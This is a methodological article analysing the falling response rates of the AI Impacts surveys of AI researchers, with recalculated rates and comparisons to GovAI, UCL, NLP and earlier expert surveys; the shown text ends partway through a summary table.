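# Falling response rates in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

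## What the surveys are and how a response rate is worked out

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI researchers estimate how fast the field will advance and what the consequences will be. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs it with collaborators at several universities. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, has led all four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Over the first three waves, the number of respondents rose from 352 to 738 to 2,778, while the published share of invited researchers who answered fell from 21% to 17% to 15%.

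AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading machine learning venues. These are mostly conferences, where machine learning researchers publish most of their work. The 2016 and 2022 waves drew on two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, JMLR. For that wave Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected the names of people who had published at any of the six during 2022, then looked for their email addresses. A list like this, from which a survey team draws the people it invites, is called a sampling frame. The team sent everyone whose address it found an advance notice, an invitation and several reminders, and offered them $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not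 mention risk, so that people's opinions about risk would not affect whether they took part.

Most questions ask for a probability, a future year or a position on a scale. Respondents estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or proving publishable theorems, and rate how much society should prioritise safety research. Much of the rest of the survey is about a hypothetical technology that AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would adopt them.

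The extremely bad outcome question, which gets the most attention, uses that definition. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist one day, then asks how good or bad they think its long-run effect on humanity will be. Respondents divide 100% among five kinds of impact. The best is an extremely good one, such as a rapid rise in human flourishing, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three in between are good overall, roughly neutral and bad overall. Extinction is only an example, so someone who fears a permanent dictatorship could also put probability in the last category. Grace counts this vagueness among the survey's real weaknesses. A separate group of questions, in three versions, concerns extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

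The survey results have drawn wide attention. In her October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts, Grace reports that the paper on the first wave was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. TIME magazine included her in its 2024 list of influential people in AI, where Pillay (2024) described the third wave as the largest survey of its kind. The results are of interest partly because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, whereas the median respondent (the middle one when all answers are put in order) gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance in each of the first three waves. But if about 85 of every 100 invited researchers did not reply, the worried ones may have been more likely to respond.

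### The response rate as a fraction

A response rate is the number of people who answered a survey divided by the number invited. Survey teams can count each number in more than one way.

In an invented survey of conference authors, the organisers copy 1,200 names from published papers, find email addresses for 1,000 of them, and send each address an invitation. Of these invitations, 100 bounce, meaning they come back as undeliverable. Of the 900 people whose invitations arrive, 150 finish the questionnaire and another 30 answer only part of it.

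| People in the denominator | Only the 150 who finished | All 180 who answered something |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 authors on the list | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| 1,000 emails sent | 15.0% | 18.0% |
| 900 emails delivered | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Removing the bounced emails raises the rate from 18.0% to 20.0%. Counting partial answers raises it from 16.7% to 20.0%. Including the authors without a known address lowers it from 18.0% to 15.0%. The highest figure is 7.5 points above the lowest, although the researchers in the example behave the same way in every cell. A change in how the rate is calculated could therefore, in principle, produce a drop as large as the six-point fall in the published ESPAI rate between 2016 and 2023, even if researchers were just as willing to answer.

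The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of American survey researchers, publishes formulas meant to make such choices visible. In AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), every case on the list falls into one of four groups: people who took part, eligible people who did not, people whose eligibility is unknown, and people who turn out not to belong to the population at all. The last group drops out of the calculation. Write *I* for complete questionnaires, *P* for partial ones, *N* for eligible nonrespondents and *U* for cases of unknown eligibility. The main formulas are then:

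- Response Rate 1 = *I* / (*I* + *P* + *N* + *U*)
- Response Rate 2 = (*I* + *P*) / (*I* + *P* + *N* + *U*)
- Response Rate 4 = (*I* + *P*) / (*I* + *P* + *N* + *eU*)
- Response Rate 6 = (*I* + *P*) / (*I* + *P* + *N*)

Rates 3 and 5 are the same as rates 4 and 6, except that they leave partial questionnaires out of the numerator. *e* is the estimated share of cases of unknown eligibility that are in fact eligible. If the 100 bounced emails in the invented survey are the unknown cases, the rate is 18.0% when *e* is 1, 18.9% when *e* is 0.5, and 20.0% when *e* is 0. AAPOR tells researchers to justify their estimate and never to choose it to raise the rate.

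An email can bounce even though the person it was sent to is still eligible for the survey. AAPOR therefore counts bounced emails as unknown cases, or as eligible nonrespondents if the list is accurate and everyone on it qualifies. That reasoning fits conference authors well, because eligibility for ESPAI depends on having published a paper in a particular year, not on having a working address. On this view, 18.0% is the better figure for the invented survey. For its 2023 rate, AI Impacts excluded bounced addresses and counted everyone who answered at least one question. This method corresponds to the bottom right cell of the table, which has the highest of the six rates. There is some support for this choice, since AAPOR also describes the population of an email survey as the people on the list who have a working address, which is in slight tension with its advice on bounces.

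Authors without a known address are a different kind of loss, because they were never invited and so could not refuse. Survey researchers call this a coverage problem. The 15.0% in the table's top row is in effect the product of two fractions: the organisers found addresses for 83.3% of the authors, and 18.0% of those answered. The 15.0% is the share of a conference's authors that answered the survey, while the 20.0% is a closer measure of how willing people were to answer once an invitation reached them.

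A response rate depends partly on how partial answers are counted. One of AAPOR's example rules treats a questionnaire as complete when the respondent has answered more than 80% of the questions and as partial when they have answered 50% to 80%. Anyone who answers less than half counts as a nonrespondent, so a person who answers one ESPAI question and closes the window would not raise the rate. This matters little for the 2023 wave, because 95% of the people who answered anything reached the final question.

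AAPOR considers it unacceptable to state only that "the response rate is X", since a reader cannot tell which formula produced it. Official statistics, like academic ones, use different formulas. The notes to the *BRFSS Summary Data Quality Report with Response Rates*, which covers an American health survey, list Response Rate 4 for the California Health Interview Survey and Response Rate 2 for the National Health Interview Survey. Any comparison between surveys, or between waves of the same survey, therefore has to start from the counts.

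### Unit and item nonresponse

The rates above describe unit nonresponse, in which an invited person answers nothing. In item nonresponse, a respondent skips a particular question or leaves before reaching it. Critics of ESPAI have sometimes confused the two, which is easy to do because AI Impacts keeps the questionnaire short by showing most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. A question with 650 answers in a survey of 2,778 people can look as if three quarters of them declined it, when most of them never saw it. Because the selection is random, the smaller group still represents all respondents.

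Few people in the 2023 survey skipped questions they saw. Grace and colleagues found that, excluding demographic, write-in and conditional questions, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered the most skipped one. The question about extremely bad outcomes was answered by 2,704 people, 97% of all respondents. The software did not let people move on without answering it, so the other 74 had presumably left the survey before reaching it.

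AI Impacts also works through a worst case for the extinction questions. It assumes that the 5% who dropped out were the least worried respondents, and that the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. This is a convincing reply to the charge that dropouts inflated the figure, but the same argument doesn't work for unit nonresponse. If the 85% of invited people who are missing would all have answered zero, the median would be zero. Ruling that out requires evidence about those people.

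Around 15% of the people who opened the 2023 questionnaire and looked at questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. They count as unit nonrespondents, although a few may have left because of what they read.

### When a low response rate does harm

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who answer differ in their views from the people who do not. For an average it has an exact size:

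bias = (1 − response rate) × (average among respondents − average among nonrespondents)

If *r* is the response rate, *A* the respondents' average answer to a question and *B* the nonrespondents' average, then the average for everyone is *rA* + (1 − *r*)*B*. Subtracting this from *A* gives (1 − *r*)(*A* − *B*), the amount by which the survey's average is too high, or too low if the result is negative. This error is the share of people who didn't respond multiplied by the gap between the two groups' averages on that question.

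Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, use spending on clothes to show that a survey with a much lower response rate can be more accurate. In both of their cases, respondents report spending an average of $201 a quarter. In the first, 95% of people respond and the other 5% spend an average of $501, so the survey's average is $15 too low. In the second, only 60% respond, but the other 40% spend an average of $228, which is much closer to the respondents' average, so the survey's average is $10.80 too low.

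The same arithmetic applies to answers about AI risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 10%. The cells show the resulting bias in percentage points.

| Average among nonrespondents | 60% respond | 21% respond | 15% respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 6% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the researchers who responded and those who didn't hold the same views. Even if their views differ, the fall in the response rate from 21% to 15% adds little bias as long as the gap between the two groups stays the same, because the share who didn't respond was already 79% in 2016 and rose only to 85%.

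The gap may change, though, and a falling response rate could then bias the results. If the rate in the bottom row fell from 21% to 15% because less worried people, who average 6%, stopped responding, the remaining respondents would average 11.6% even though opinion in the field as a whole had not changed. The reported average would rise from one wave to the next, which researchers can check for in the data.

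Nonrespondents sometimes differ a great deal from respondents. A National Academies volume on survey nonresponse cites an American health survey that included an eye examination for signs of diabetes. Nonrespondents to the examination were 59% more likely than the main survey's respondents to report poor or fair health. A survey team usually doesn't know the nonrespondents' average, but one remedy is to persuade a sample of them to answer. Groves and Couper calculate that when few people respond and the gap between the two groups is very large, answers from as few as seven of these nonrespondents can be enough to reveal it.

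Groves and Couper also suggest treating each invited person as having some probability of answering, which the survey's design can raise or lower. If the rate is calculated the same way each time, a fall means that the average probability has dropped, and there are three main possible explanations. The first is survey fatigue, meaning that earlier requests, from AI Impacts or others, have left researchers less willing to answer another one. The second is larger invitation lists, which would have lowered the rate if recruiting many thousands of people at once meant less reliable addresses, less personal contact or invitations to people less interested in the subject. The third is a change in who publishes at these conferences, with the newer researchers answering surveys less often.

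## Response rates in the AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2024

The published rates of 21%, 17% and 15% come from waves that differed considerably in size and in how long they stayed open. In 2016 the survey team wrote to 1,634 people and collected answers for eight weeks. In 2023 it emailed more than 20,000 people and closed the survey nine days after sending most of the invitations. AI Impacts has reported counts for three of the four waves.

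| Wave | Sampling frame | Questionnaire open | Invited | Answered | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Part of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 11 to 24 October 2023 | 20,066, of which 1,607 bounced | 2,778 | 15% |
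| 2024 | unknown | unknown | tens of thousands | unknown | none |

The 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), covered everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS). Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 responded. That is 21.5%, which would normally round to 22%, so the published rate of 21% is slightly low. Without rounding, the response rate fell 6.5 points between 2016 and 2023. The team does not report how many authors the two conferences had in 2015, so readers cannot tell how many it failed to find an address for.

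The 2022 wave drew on the same two conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team took the 2021 authors, randomly set some aside for another group's survey, and contacted those of the rest whose addresses it could find. Of roughly 4,271 people contacted, 738 (17.3%) responded, some only in part. That summer AI Impacts also wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 wave or a similar 2019 survey, to compare the same people's answers over time. It describes this recontact panel separately, which suggests that all 738 respondents came from the 4,271. If the 738 include panel members who had not published at either conference in 2021, the true 2022 rate was lower than 17.3%.

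The 2023 survey is the only one whose losses can be traced from start to finish. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 (92%). Emails to 1,607 of those addresses (8%) bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. From these, 2,778 people answered at least one question, and 95% of them (about 2,640) finished the questionnaire. The pilot groups, who made up a tenth of the addresses, were invited on 11 October and everyone else on 15 October. The questionnaire closed on 24 October.

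### The same rates on common denominators

The published 2023 response rate of 15.0% is a share of working addresses. The same responses are 13.8% of all emails and about 12.7% of the names collected. If only finished questionnaires count, the rate is 14.3% of working addresses.

The 2023 response rate comparable with the earlier ones is 15.0% if the counts of 1,634 for 2016 and 4,271 for 2022 exclude bounced emails, and 13.8% if they include them. Grace and colleagues do not mention bounces for 2016. AI Impacts published its first 2022 results page on the day the survey closed and later revised it, but neither version mentions bounces. All three accounts refer to people "contacted", but the paper on the 2023 wave uses the word for only the 18,459 working addresses in one place and for all 20,066 emails in another.

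The table therefore shows both possibilities. It uses the 2023 bounce rate of 8% for the earlier waves, which is a guess. At that rate, about 342 emails would have bounced in 2022, leaving 3,929 working addresses and a response rate of 18.8%.

| What the earlier counts contain | Denominator | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working addresses only | Working addresses | 21.5% | 17.3% | 15.0% |
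| Working addresses only | All emails | 19.8% | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| All emails, with bounces | Working addresses | 23.4% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| All emails, with bounces | All emails | 21.5% | 17.3% | 13.8% |

The rate falls at each step in every row, by a total of between 6.0 and 8.4 percentage points from 2016 to 2023. The 2023 rate was 70% of the 2016 rate if the earlier counts leave out bounced emails, and 64% if they include them. AI Impacts says that in 2022 it contacted those whose addresses it could find, which sounds more like a count of emails sent than of emails delivered. If that is right, and the same is true of 2016, the bottom row is the fairest comparison on all emails. In that row, the rate falls by a fifth at each step.

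A change in how AI Impacts calculated response rates does not explain the fall. Its treatment of bounced emails either made no difference or hid part of the decline. The 2022 and 2023 rates would agree only if about 20% of the 2022 emails bounced, AI Impacts had already removed them from the 4,271, and response rates should be calculated from all emails sent. Even then, the response rate among people who received invitations would have fallen from 17.3% in 2022 to 15.0% in 2023.

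The response rate calculated from the list of names cannot be compared over time because AI Impacts reports the number of names only for 2023. The rate for finished questionnaires has the same limitation.

Comparing response rates also requires counting respondents the same way in each survey. AI Impacts counted partial answers in both 2022 and 2023, but it does not give the rule it used in 2022. Both surveys asked each respondent when machines will outperform humans, either at all tasks (the HLMI question) or in all occupations. After data cleaning, the two versions together had 663 usable answers in 2022 and 2,488 in 2023, or 90% of respondents in each survey. This suggests that AI Impacts counted respondents in much the same way both times.

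In 2023, 97% of respondents answered the extremely bad outcome question, but in 2022 only 559 did, or 76%. AI Impacts does not state whether every 2022 respondent received that question. If they all did, far more people left partway through in 2022, and the share of invited researchers who reached the question did not fall. It was 13.1% in 2022, and in 2023 it was 13.5% of all emails or 14.6% of working addresses. If the software showed the question to a random three quarters or so of respondents, 559 answers would be expected. This uncertainty could weaken the case for a decline between 2022 and 2023 more than any other in the counts. AI Impacts has posted the anonymised 2022 answers, which may show whether every respondent received the question.

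### The 406 respondents of 2016

To look for nonresponse bias in the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues compared their respondents with 399 randomly chosen authors who had not replied. They looked up each person's gender, citation count, years in the field and region of undergraduate study. The comparison includes 406 respondents, 54 more than the 352 they report as the survey's total, and they do not explain the difference.

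Grace and colleagues did have data on 406 people, so that figure is not a misprint. They reported that 30.5% of respondents had studied in Asia. That matches 124 people out of 406, but no whole number of people out of 352, since 107 would be 30.4% and 108 would be 30.7%. The shares for all six regional groups, including people whose region the team could not find, convert to 124, 110, 29, 103, 6 and 34 people, which add up to 406.

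Most likely, 406 people answered something and 352 answered enough to count. The later paper on the 2023 wave lists 259 answers from 2016 to the question about all tasks and 97 to the one about all occupations, before data cleaning. If nobody received both versions, at least 356 people answered one of them, four more than the reported total. This is weak evidence for the explanation, since a few duplicate records would produce the same excess. The 406 could also include people from the pilot studies, or people who opened the questionnaire and left it blank.

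If all 406 people were among the 1,634 invited authors and answered at least one question, the rule AI Impacts used in 2023 would give a 2016 response rate of 24.8%. The fall from 2016 to 2023 would then be 9.8 points on the published denominators, about 1.5 times the fall in the published rates. In that case, the 352 would be closer to a count of finished questionnaires. The 2023 rate for finished questionnaires was 14.3%, so the fall on that basis would be 7.2 points. If the extra 54 came from the pilot studies or answered no questions, the 2016 rate remains 21.5%. The published count gives the lower of the plausible rates for 2016, so resolving the discrepancy would not make the decline smaller.

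### Whether chance could explain the falls

Suppose that researchers were equally likely to answer in two successive waves. The two rates would still differ a little, because each person decides separately and the total varies from one survey to the next. The usual size of such a difference is its standard error:

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Between 2016 and 2022 the response rate fell by 4.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.17 points, so the fall was about 3.6 standard errors. If only working addresses are counted for 2023, the rate fell by another 2.2 points between 2022 and 2023, with a standard error of 0.64 points, or about 3.5 standard errors. If willingness to answer had not changed, a gap as large as either of these would occur less than once in 2,000 comparisons.

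The 2016 survey would have received 282 responses at the 2022 response rate, 70 fewer than it did. The 2022 survey would have received 643 at the 2023 rate, 95 fewer than it did. If the 2022 count includes bounced emails and the 2023 rate is calculated from all 20,066 emails, the fall from 2022 to 2023 grows to 3.4 percentage points, or about 5.5 standard errors.

This calculation assumes that invited researchers decide independently, which isn't quite true. People in the same laboratory talk to each other, and one university's spam filter can block the invitation for everyone who works there. Such clustering makes the real standard error larger than the formula gives. The standard error would have to be about 1.8 times as large to bring either fall in the response rate below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors. That would be equivalent to fewer than a third of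 the invited researchers deciding independently.

If an average of *m* invited people share an institution and their decisions to respond have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the response rate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 people per institution, a correlation of about 0.12 would be enough to make the fall from 2022 to 2023 unremarkable. That seems high for a decision about whether to fill in a questionnaire, though a few very large employers could make some clusters much bigger than 20, and a lower correlation would then be enough. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall between 2016 and 2022, and an unlikely one for the smaller fall that followed.

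The choice of denominator creates more uncertainty in these response rates than sampling error does. Counting only working addresses instead of all emails changes the 2023 rate by 1.2 percentage points, while the standard error of that rate is about 0.26 points. More respondents would not reduce the uncertainty about the denominator, but a published count of the emails that bounced in 2016 and 2022 would help.

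### The unpublished 2024 wave

AI Impacts does not appear to have published any results from the 2024 wave, so its response rate is unknown. In July 2025 AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for newer surveys with findings similar to the 2023 wave's. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon, and at the end of October 2025 AI Impacts still listed them as coming soon in its FAQ. It has not said when in 2024 the questionnaire was open, which venues' authors it invited or how many people answered. The only indication of size is Grace's remark in a footnote to the FAQ that invitations went to tens of thousands of people.

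The delay is unusual for AI Impacts, which published its first 2022 results on the day that wave closed and its paper on the 2023 wave less than three months after that one closed. There is no evidence that the delay is related to the response rate, and a low rate would be an odd reason for it, since the team has reported falling rates before.

The missing 2024 response rate may be the best test of the decline in the series. The number of invitations and the set of venues both changed between 2022 and 2023. If the 2024 wave used the same six venues as 2023, it would be the first to follow a wave of similar size and composition. It would also be large enough to detect small changes. With 20,000 working addresses, a difference of about 0.7 points from the 2023 rate would be statistically significant at the conventional threshold, so a 2024 rate below roughly 14.3% would mean that the decline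 had continued without a longer list or new venues to account for it. A rate close to 15% would point to a one-time drop in 2023, when the list and venues changed. The two rates would be comparable only if AI Impacts calculated them the same way.

AI Impacts has not announced a wave for 2025 or 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That survey cannot count as a fifth wave without confirmation that AI Impacts ran it.

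## Response rates in GovAI, NLP and other surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has published no response rate since its 2023 survey, so later evidence of how willing AI researchers are to answer surveys has to come from other teams. Those teams' response rates range from 41% in a 2016 poll to 2.8% in 2026. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences in willingness, but much of it comes from whom each team invited, how it contacted them and which replies it counted.

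### One GovAI survey with two response rates

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford, surveyed machine learning researchers in September and October 2019. It invited people who had published in 2018 at NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences from which ESPAI drew its 2016 and 2022 samples, which makes it the closest outside comparison for the early part of the series. The questionnaire took a median of 17 minutes and covered ethics, immigration and the pace of AI progress. GovAI's team published the results in separate papers with different response rates. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports 17% (524 of 3,030 researchers), while *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 20% (524 of 2,652).

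The total of 2,652 covers authors from the 2018 conferences. The total of 3,030 also includes people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey and whom GovAI invited again. Zhang and colleagues treat those people as a separate panel of 352, of whom 84 replied. The two groups add up to 3,004, which leaves 26 people in the larger total unexplained.

The numerator is a bigger problem than the denominator. Both papers use 524 respondents, although only Zwetsloot and colleagues include the panel in the total they divide by. If the 524 include the 84 panel members, Zhang and colleagues divided too many respondents by 2,652. If not, Zwetsloot and colleagues left the panel members out of the numerator while counting them in the denominator.

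| Who the 524 respondents are | Rate among the 2,652 authors from 2018 | Rate among all 3,030 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors from 2018 and panel members | 16.6% (440 people) | 17.3% (524 people) |
| Authors from 2018 only | 19.8% (524 people) | 20.1% (608 people) |

The first row looks more likely. To check for nonresponse bias, Zhang and colleagues collected demographic details on 446 randomly chosen nonrespondents and "all our respondents". The analysis covers 970 people, so there were 524 respondents. The first row also fits the 296 responses in their forecasting analysis, which remained after they removed 214 people who had not answered the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities fell over time when they should have risen, and 2 who typed unintelligible text. The panel members could be among the 214, because GovAI asked them about AI Impacts' older definition of HLMI and asked the 2018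 authors about a new one. This is an inference, though, and a mistake in the earlier paper would also explain the numbers.

Which row is used affects when the decline in response rates seems to have started. If 16.6% of the 2018 authors answered GovAI, the rate at these two conferences may already have dropped from 21.5% in 2016 to about its 2022 level by 2019. If 19.8% did, the figures fit a gradual decline. The two published GovAI rates differ by 2.5 percentage points, slightly more than the ESPAI rate fell between 2022 and 2023. The headline rates of AI surveys often differ by about this much.

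GovAI's forecasts are based on 296 responses, from only 11% of the 2018 authors. Some answers are missing because a technical error removed questions from part of the sample's questionnaires. The team sent out a corrected version in March 2020, five months after the survey had closed.

Respondents were more junior than nonrespondents. Among respondents, 33% were PhD students and 80% worked in academia, compared with 20% and 68% of the sampled nonrespondents. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying response bias overall. They also describe their response rate as higher than in the other surveys of AI researchers they reviewed, which is hard to reconcile with the 21% response rate of the 2016 wave, whose respondents they had invited again.

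### GovAI's return to the authors of 2022

GovAI surveyed AI researchers again in May 2024, with several universities, on whether AI systems could have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel from a point of view. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 9,407 of the 10,550 researchers emailed received the message. Of these, 582 answered at least the first question and 502 reached the end. The 582 were 6.2% of those who received the message and 5.5% of all those emailed.

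GovAI drew its invitees at random from the same population as the 2023 wave of ESPAI, the 2022 authors at six venues, and Dreksler and colleagues cite the AI Impacts paper for this sampling frame. They don't say that they reused AI Impacts' file of addresses, but they probably did. The bounce rates are consistent with this, since 8% of emails bounced for AI Impacts in October 2023 and 10.8% for GovAI seven months later, after more people would have changed jobs.

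AI Impacts and GovAI surveyed the same population of authors within a year of each other. Both offered $50, kept the invitation vague, counted anyone who answered one question as a respondent, and excluded bounced emails from the denominator. The response rate was 15.0% for AI Impacts and 6.2% for GovAI. This difference of 8.8 points is larger than the fall in the ESPAI rate since 2016. Since the population was the same and GovAI's list was about half as long, neither a change in population nor a longer list can explain the difference.

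Length may explain part of the difference. GovAI's questionnaire took a median of 30 minutes, compared with 16 for ESPAI, although the software's timer also ran while people left the page open. Of those who started, 86% finished GovAI's questionnaire and 95% finished ESPAI's. The topic also differed, but it could only have put off people who opened the questionnaire, because the invitation mentioned nothing more specific than AI.

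Reminders may matter more. AI Impacts sent several in 2023, while GovAI mentions none in describing its recruitment. In a footnote to its FAQ, AI Impacts reports that its trial invitations in 2022 had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders and about 17% after several. If GovAI sent only one email, the right comparison for its 6.2% is the 8% to 9% before reminders, and most of the gap disappears. Survey fatigue could account for some of the rest, since many of the people GovAI emailed had probably received AI Impacts' emails the previous autumn.

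### Large surveys without payment

A month after GovAI's survey, a team at University College London (UCL) began a much larger one. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) gave the first account of it, and a paper followed a year later. The team wanted to reach people in companies and the public sector as well as academics, so it took names from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals. It found 165,226 people who had posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them at random. They received one invitation and two reminders, had a month to reply, and were not paid.

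AI Impacts puts this survey's response rate at 4% and sets it beside its own 15%. The UCL team reports a different figure. In the paper, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, give a rate of 7.6%. Both figures have the same denominator:

- 7,595 people started the questionnaire (7.6%)
- 5,318 finished it (5.3%)
- 4,260 were in the final analysis (4.3%), after the team removed, among others, people who had not ticked "yes" on the consent form

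O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, citing AAPOR's Response Rate 6. Some of the 2,277 people who started the survey but didn't finish must have left too early to count even as partial respondents under AAPOR's example rule, so 7.6% is too high by that standard.

AI Impacts' comparison errs in the other direction. Its 15% for ESPAI counts partial answers and excludes bounced emails, while its 4% for UCL excludes more than a thousand finished questionnaires and divides by every email sent. Finished questionnaires as a share of all emails sent were 13.2% for ESPAI and 5.3% for UCL, so ESPAI's rate was about two and a half times UCL's, rather than nearly four times. The gap may be smaller still among people the emails reached, because some of UCL's addresses came from papers more than four years old, but the UCL paper doesn't report how many emails bounced.

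UCL's sampling frame also included people with a looser connection to AI, such as scientists who apply it in other fields. A quarter of respondents said their job involved AI less than "mostly". Such people may have less reason to answer, but data from respondents alone can't confirm this.

O'Donovan and colleagues also report a response rate of 8% for a survey of AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who wrote only to the corresponding author of each paper. The UCL team infers that writing to all authors made almost no difference. The two surveys took their names from different databases, though, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

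*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had the lowest rate. Its researchers sent individual emails to 3,445 authors from the 2026 meeting of AAAI, one of the ESPAI venues, and 98 (2.8%) completed the questionnaire. At CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, 128 of 3,010 did (4.3%). The survey was about how scholars check citations, which has no obvious appeal for AI researchers, and it was meant only for people with experience of peer review. Many of the AAAI authors may have ignored the email because they had none. A stricter calculation would remove them from the denominator and raise the rate by an unknown amount.

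### Coverage in the NLP Community Metasurvey

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022. They asked respondents for their opinions on disputed questions and for guesses about their colleagues' answers, and so called it a metasurvey. Their target group was the 6,323 people in the publication record who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They received 480 complete responses, but only 327 came from people who reported meeting that definition, which the team estimated as "about 5%" of the target group.

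That figure is the share of a community that took part, not a response rate in the ESPAI sense, because the team had no list of invitees. The team advertised through the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), on Twitter, in Slack channels and on WeChat, and four members handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin. It also sent personal invitations to some senior authors, drawn from 568 people who each had at least eight qualifying papers, and promised to give $10 to charity for each respondent. Nobody knows how many of the 6,323 heard about the survey.

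The 5% is therefore the share of people who heard about the survey multiplied by the share of those people who answered, and neither share is known. If a third of the community had heard of it, about 15% of those people answered, as in the 2023 wave of ESPAI. If nine in ten had, fewer than 6% did. The nearest ESPAI equivalent is the 12.7% of all names collected in 2023, since that denominator also includes people who never received an invitation. Even that comparison is inexact, because ESPAI accepted authors with a single paper and wrote to almost all of them.

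Unlike a list of invitees, an open call also lets people select themselves, and the email to ACL members told them in advance what the survey was for. Michael and colleagues found that 58% of their respondents were from the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and that 8% were from Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26%. They suspect that Twitter and their own personal networks caused much of this. The NLP survey's clearest weakness is who heard about it, so the gap between 5% and 15% doesn't necessarily mean that more people refused to take part.

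### Small early polls with high rates

Before 2016, surveys of AI experts were small and often went to people who knew the organisers. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, with seven questions and two reminders. They received 170 answers from 549 people, or 31%. The overall rate conceals a wide spread:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Rate | Average probability of an "extremely bad" impact |
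|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the top two rows, and they attribute the differences in response to this. Those groups made up 36% of the people invited and 68% of the respondents. They were also more worried, which raised the poll's overall figure for an extremely bad impact to 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, rather than the number who answered, would lower it to about 12%. This calculation is rough, since it assumes that 26 Greek respondents represent 250 members, but it shows how a poll with a 31% response rate can be badly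 skewed when willingness to answer is correlated with opinion.

The 41% response rate sometimes attributed to Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, comes from a poll by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, which Walsh describes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). In March 2016, Etzioni wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a title that honours senior researchers, and 80 replied. He asked when superintelligence would arrive and offered four answers, so taking part required almost no effort.

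Walsh ran a survey in early 2017 but gives no response rate for it. He received 200 completed questionnaires from authors at two AI conferences and 101 from robotics experts. He kept sending questionnaires to robotics experts until he had at least 100 replies. This target set the number of respondents in advance, so only the number of invitations could vary. Without the number of invitations, the survey can't be used to estimate how willing researchers were to respond.

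### The surveys side by side

The table below gives each survey's published rate. Dashes mark missing information.

| Survey | Year | Sampling frame | Invited | Respondents | Rate | Payment | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-group poll | 2012–13 | Two sets of conference participants, a Greek association, the 100 most cited authors | 549 | 170 | 31% | — | Two |
| Etzioni's poll | 2016 | Fellows of the AI association AAAI | 193 | 80 | 41% | — | — |
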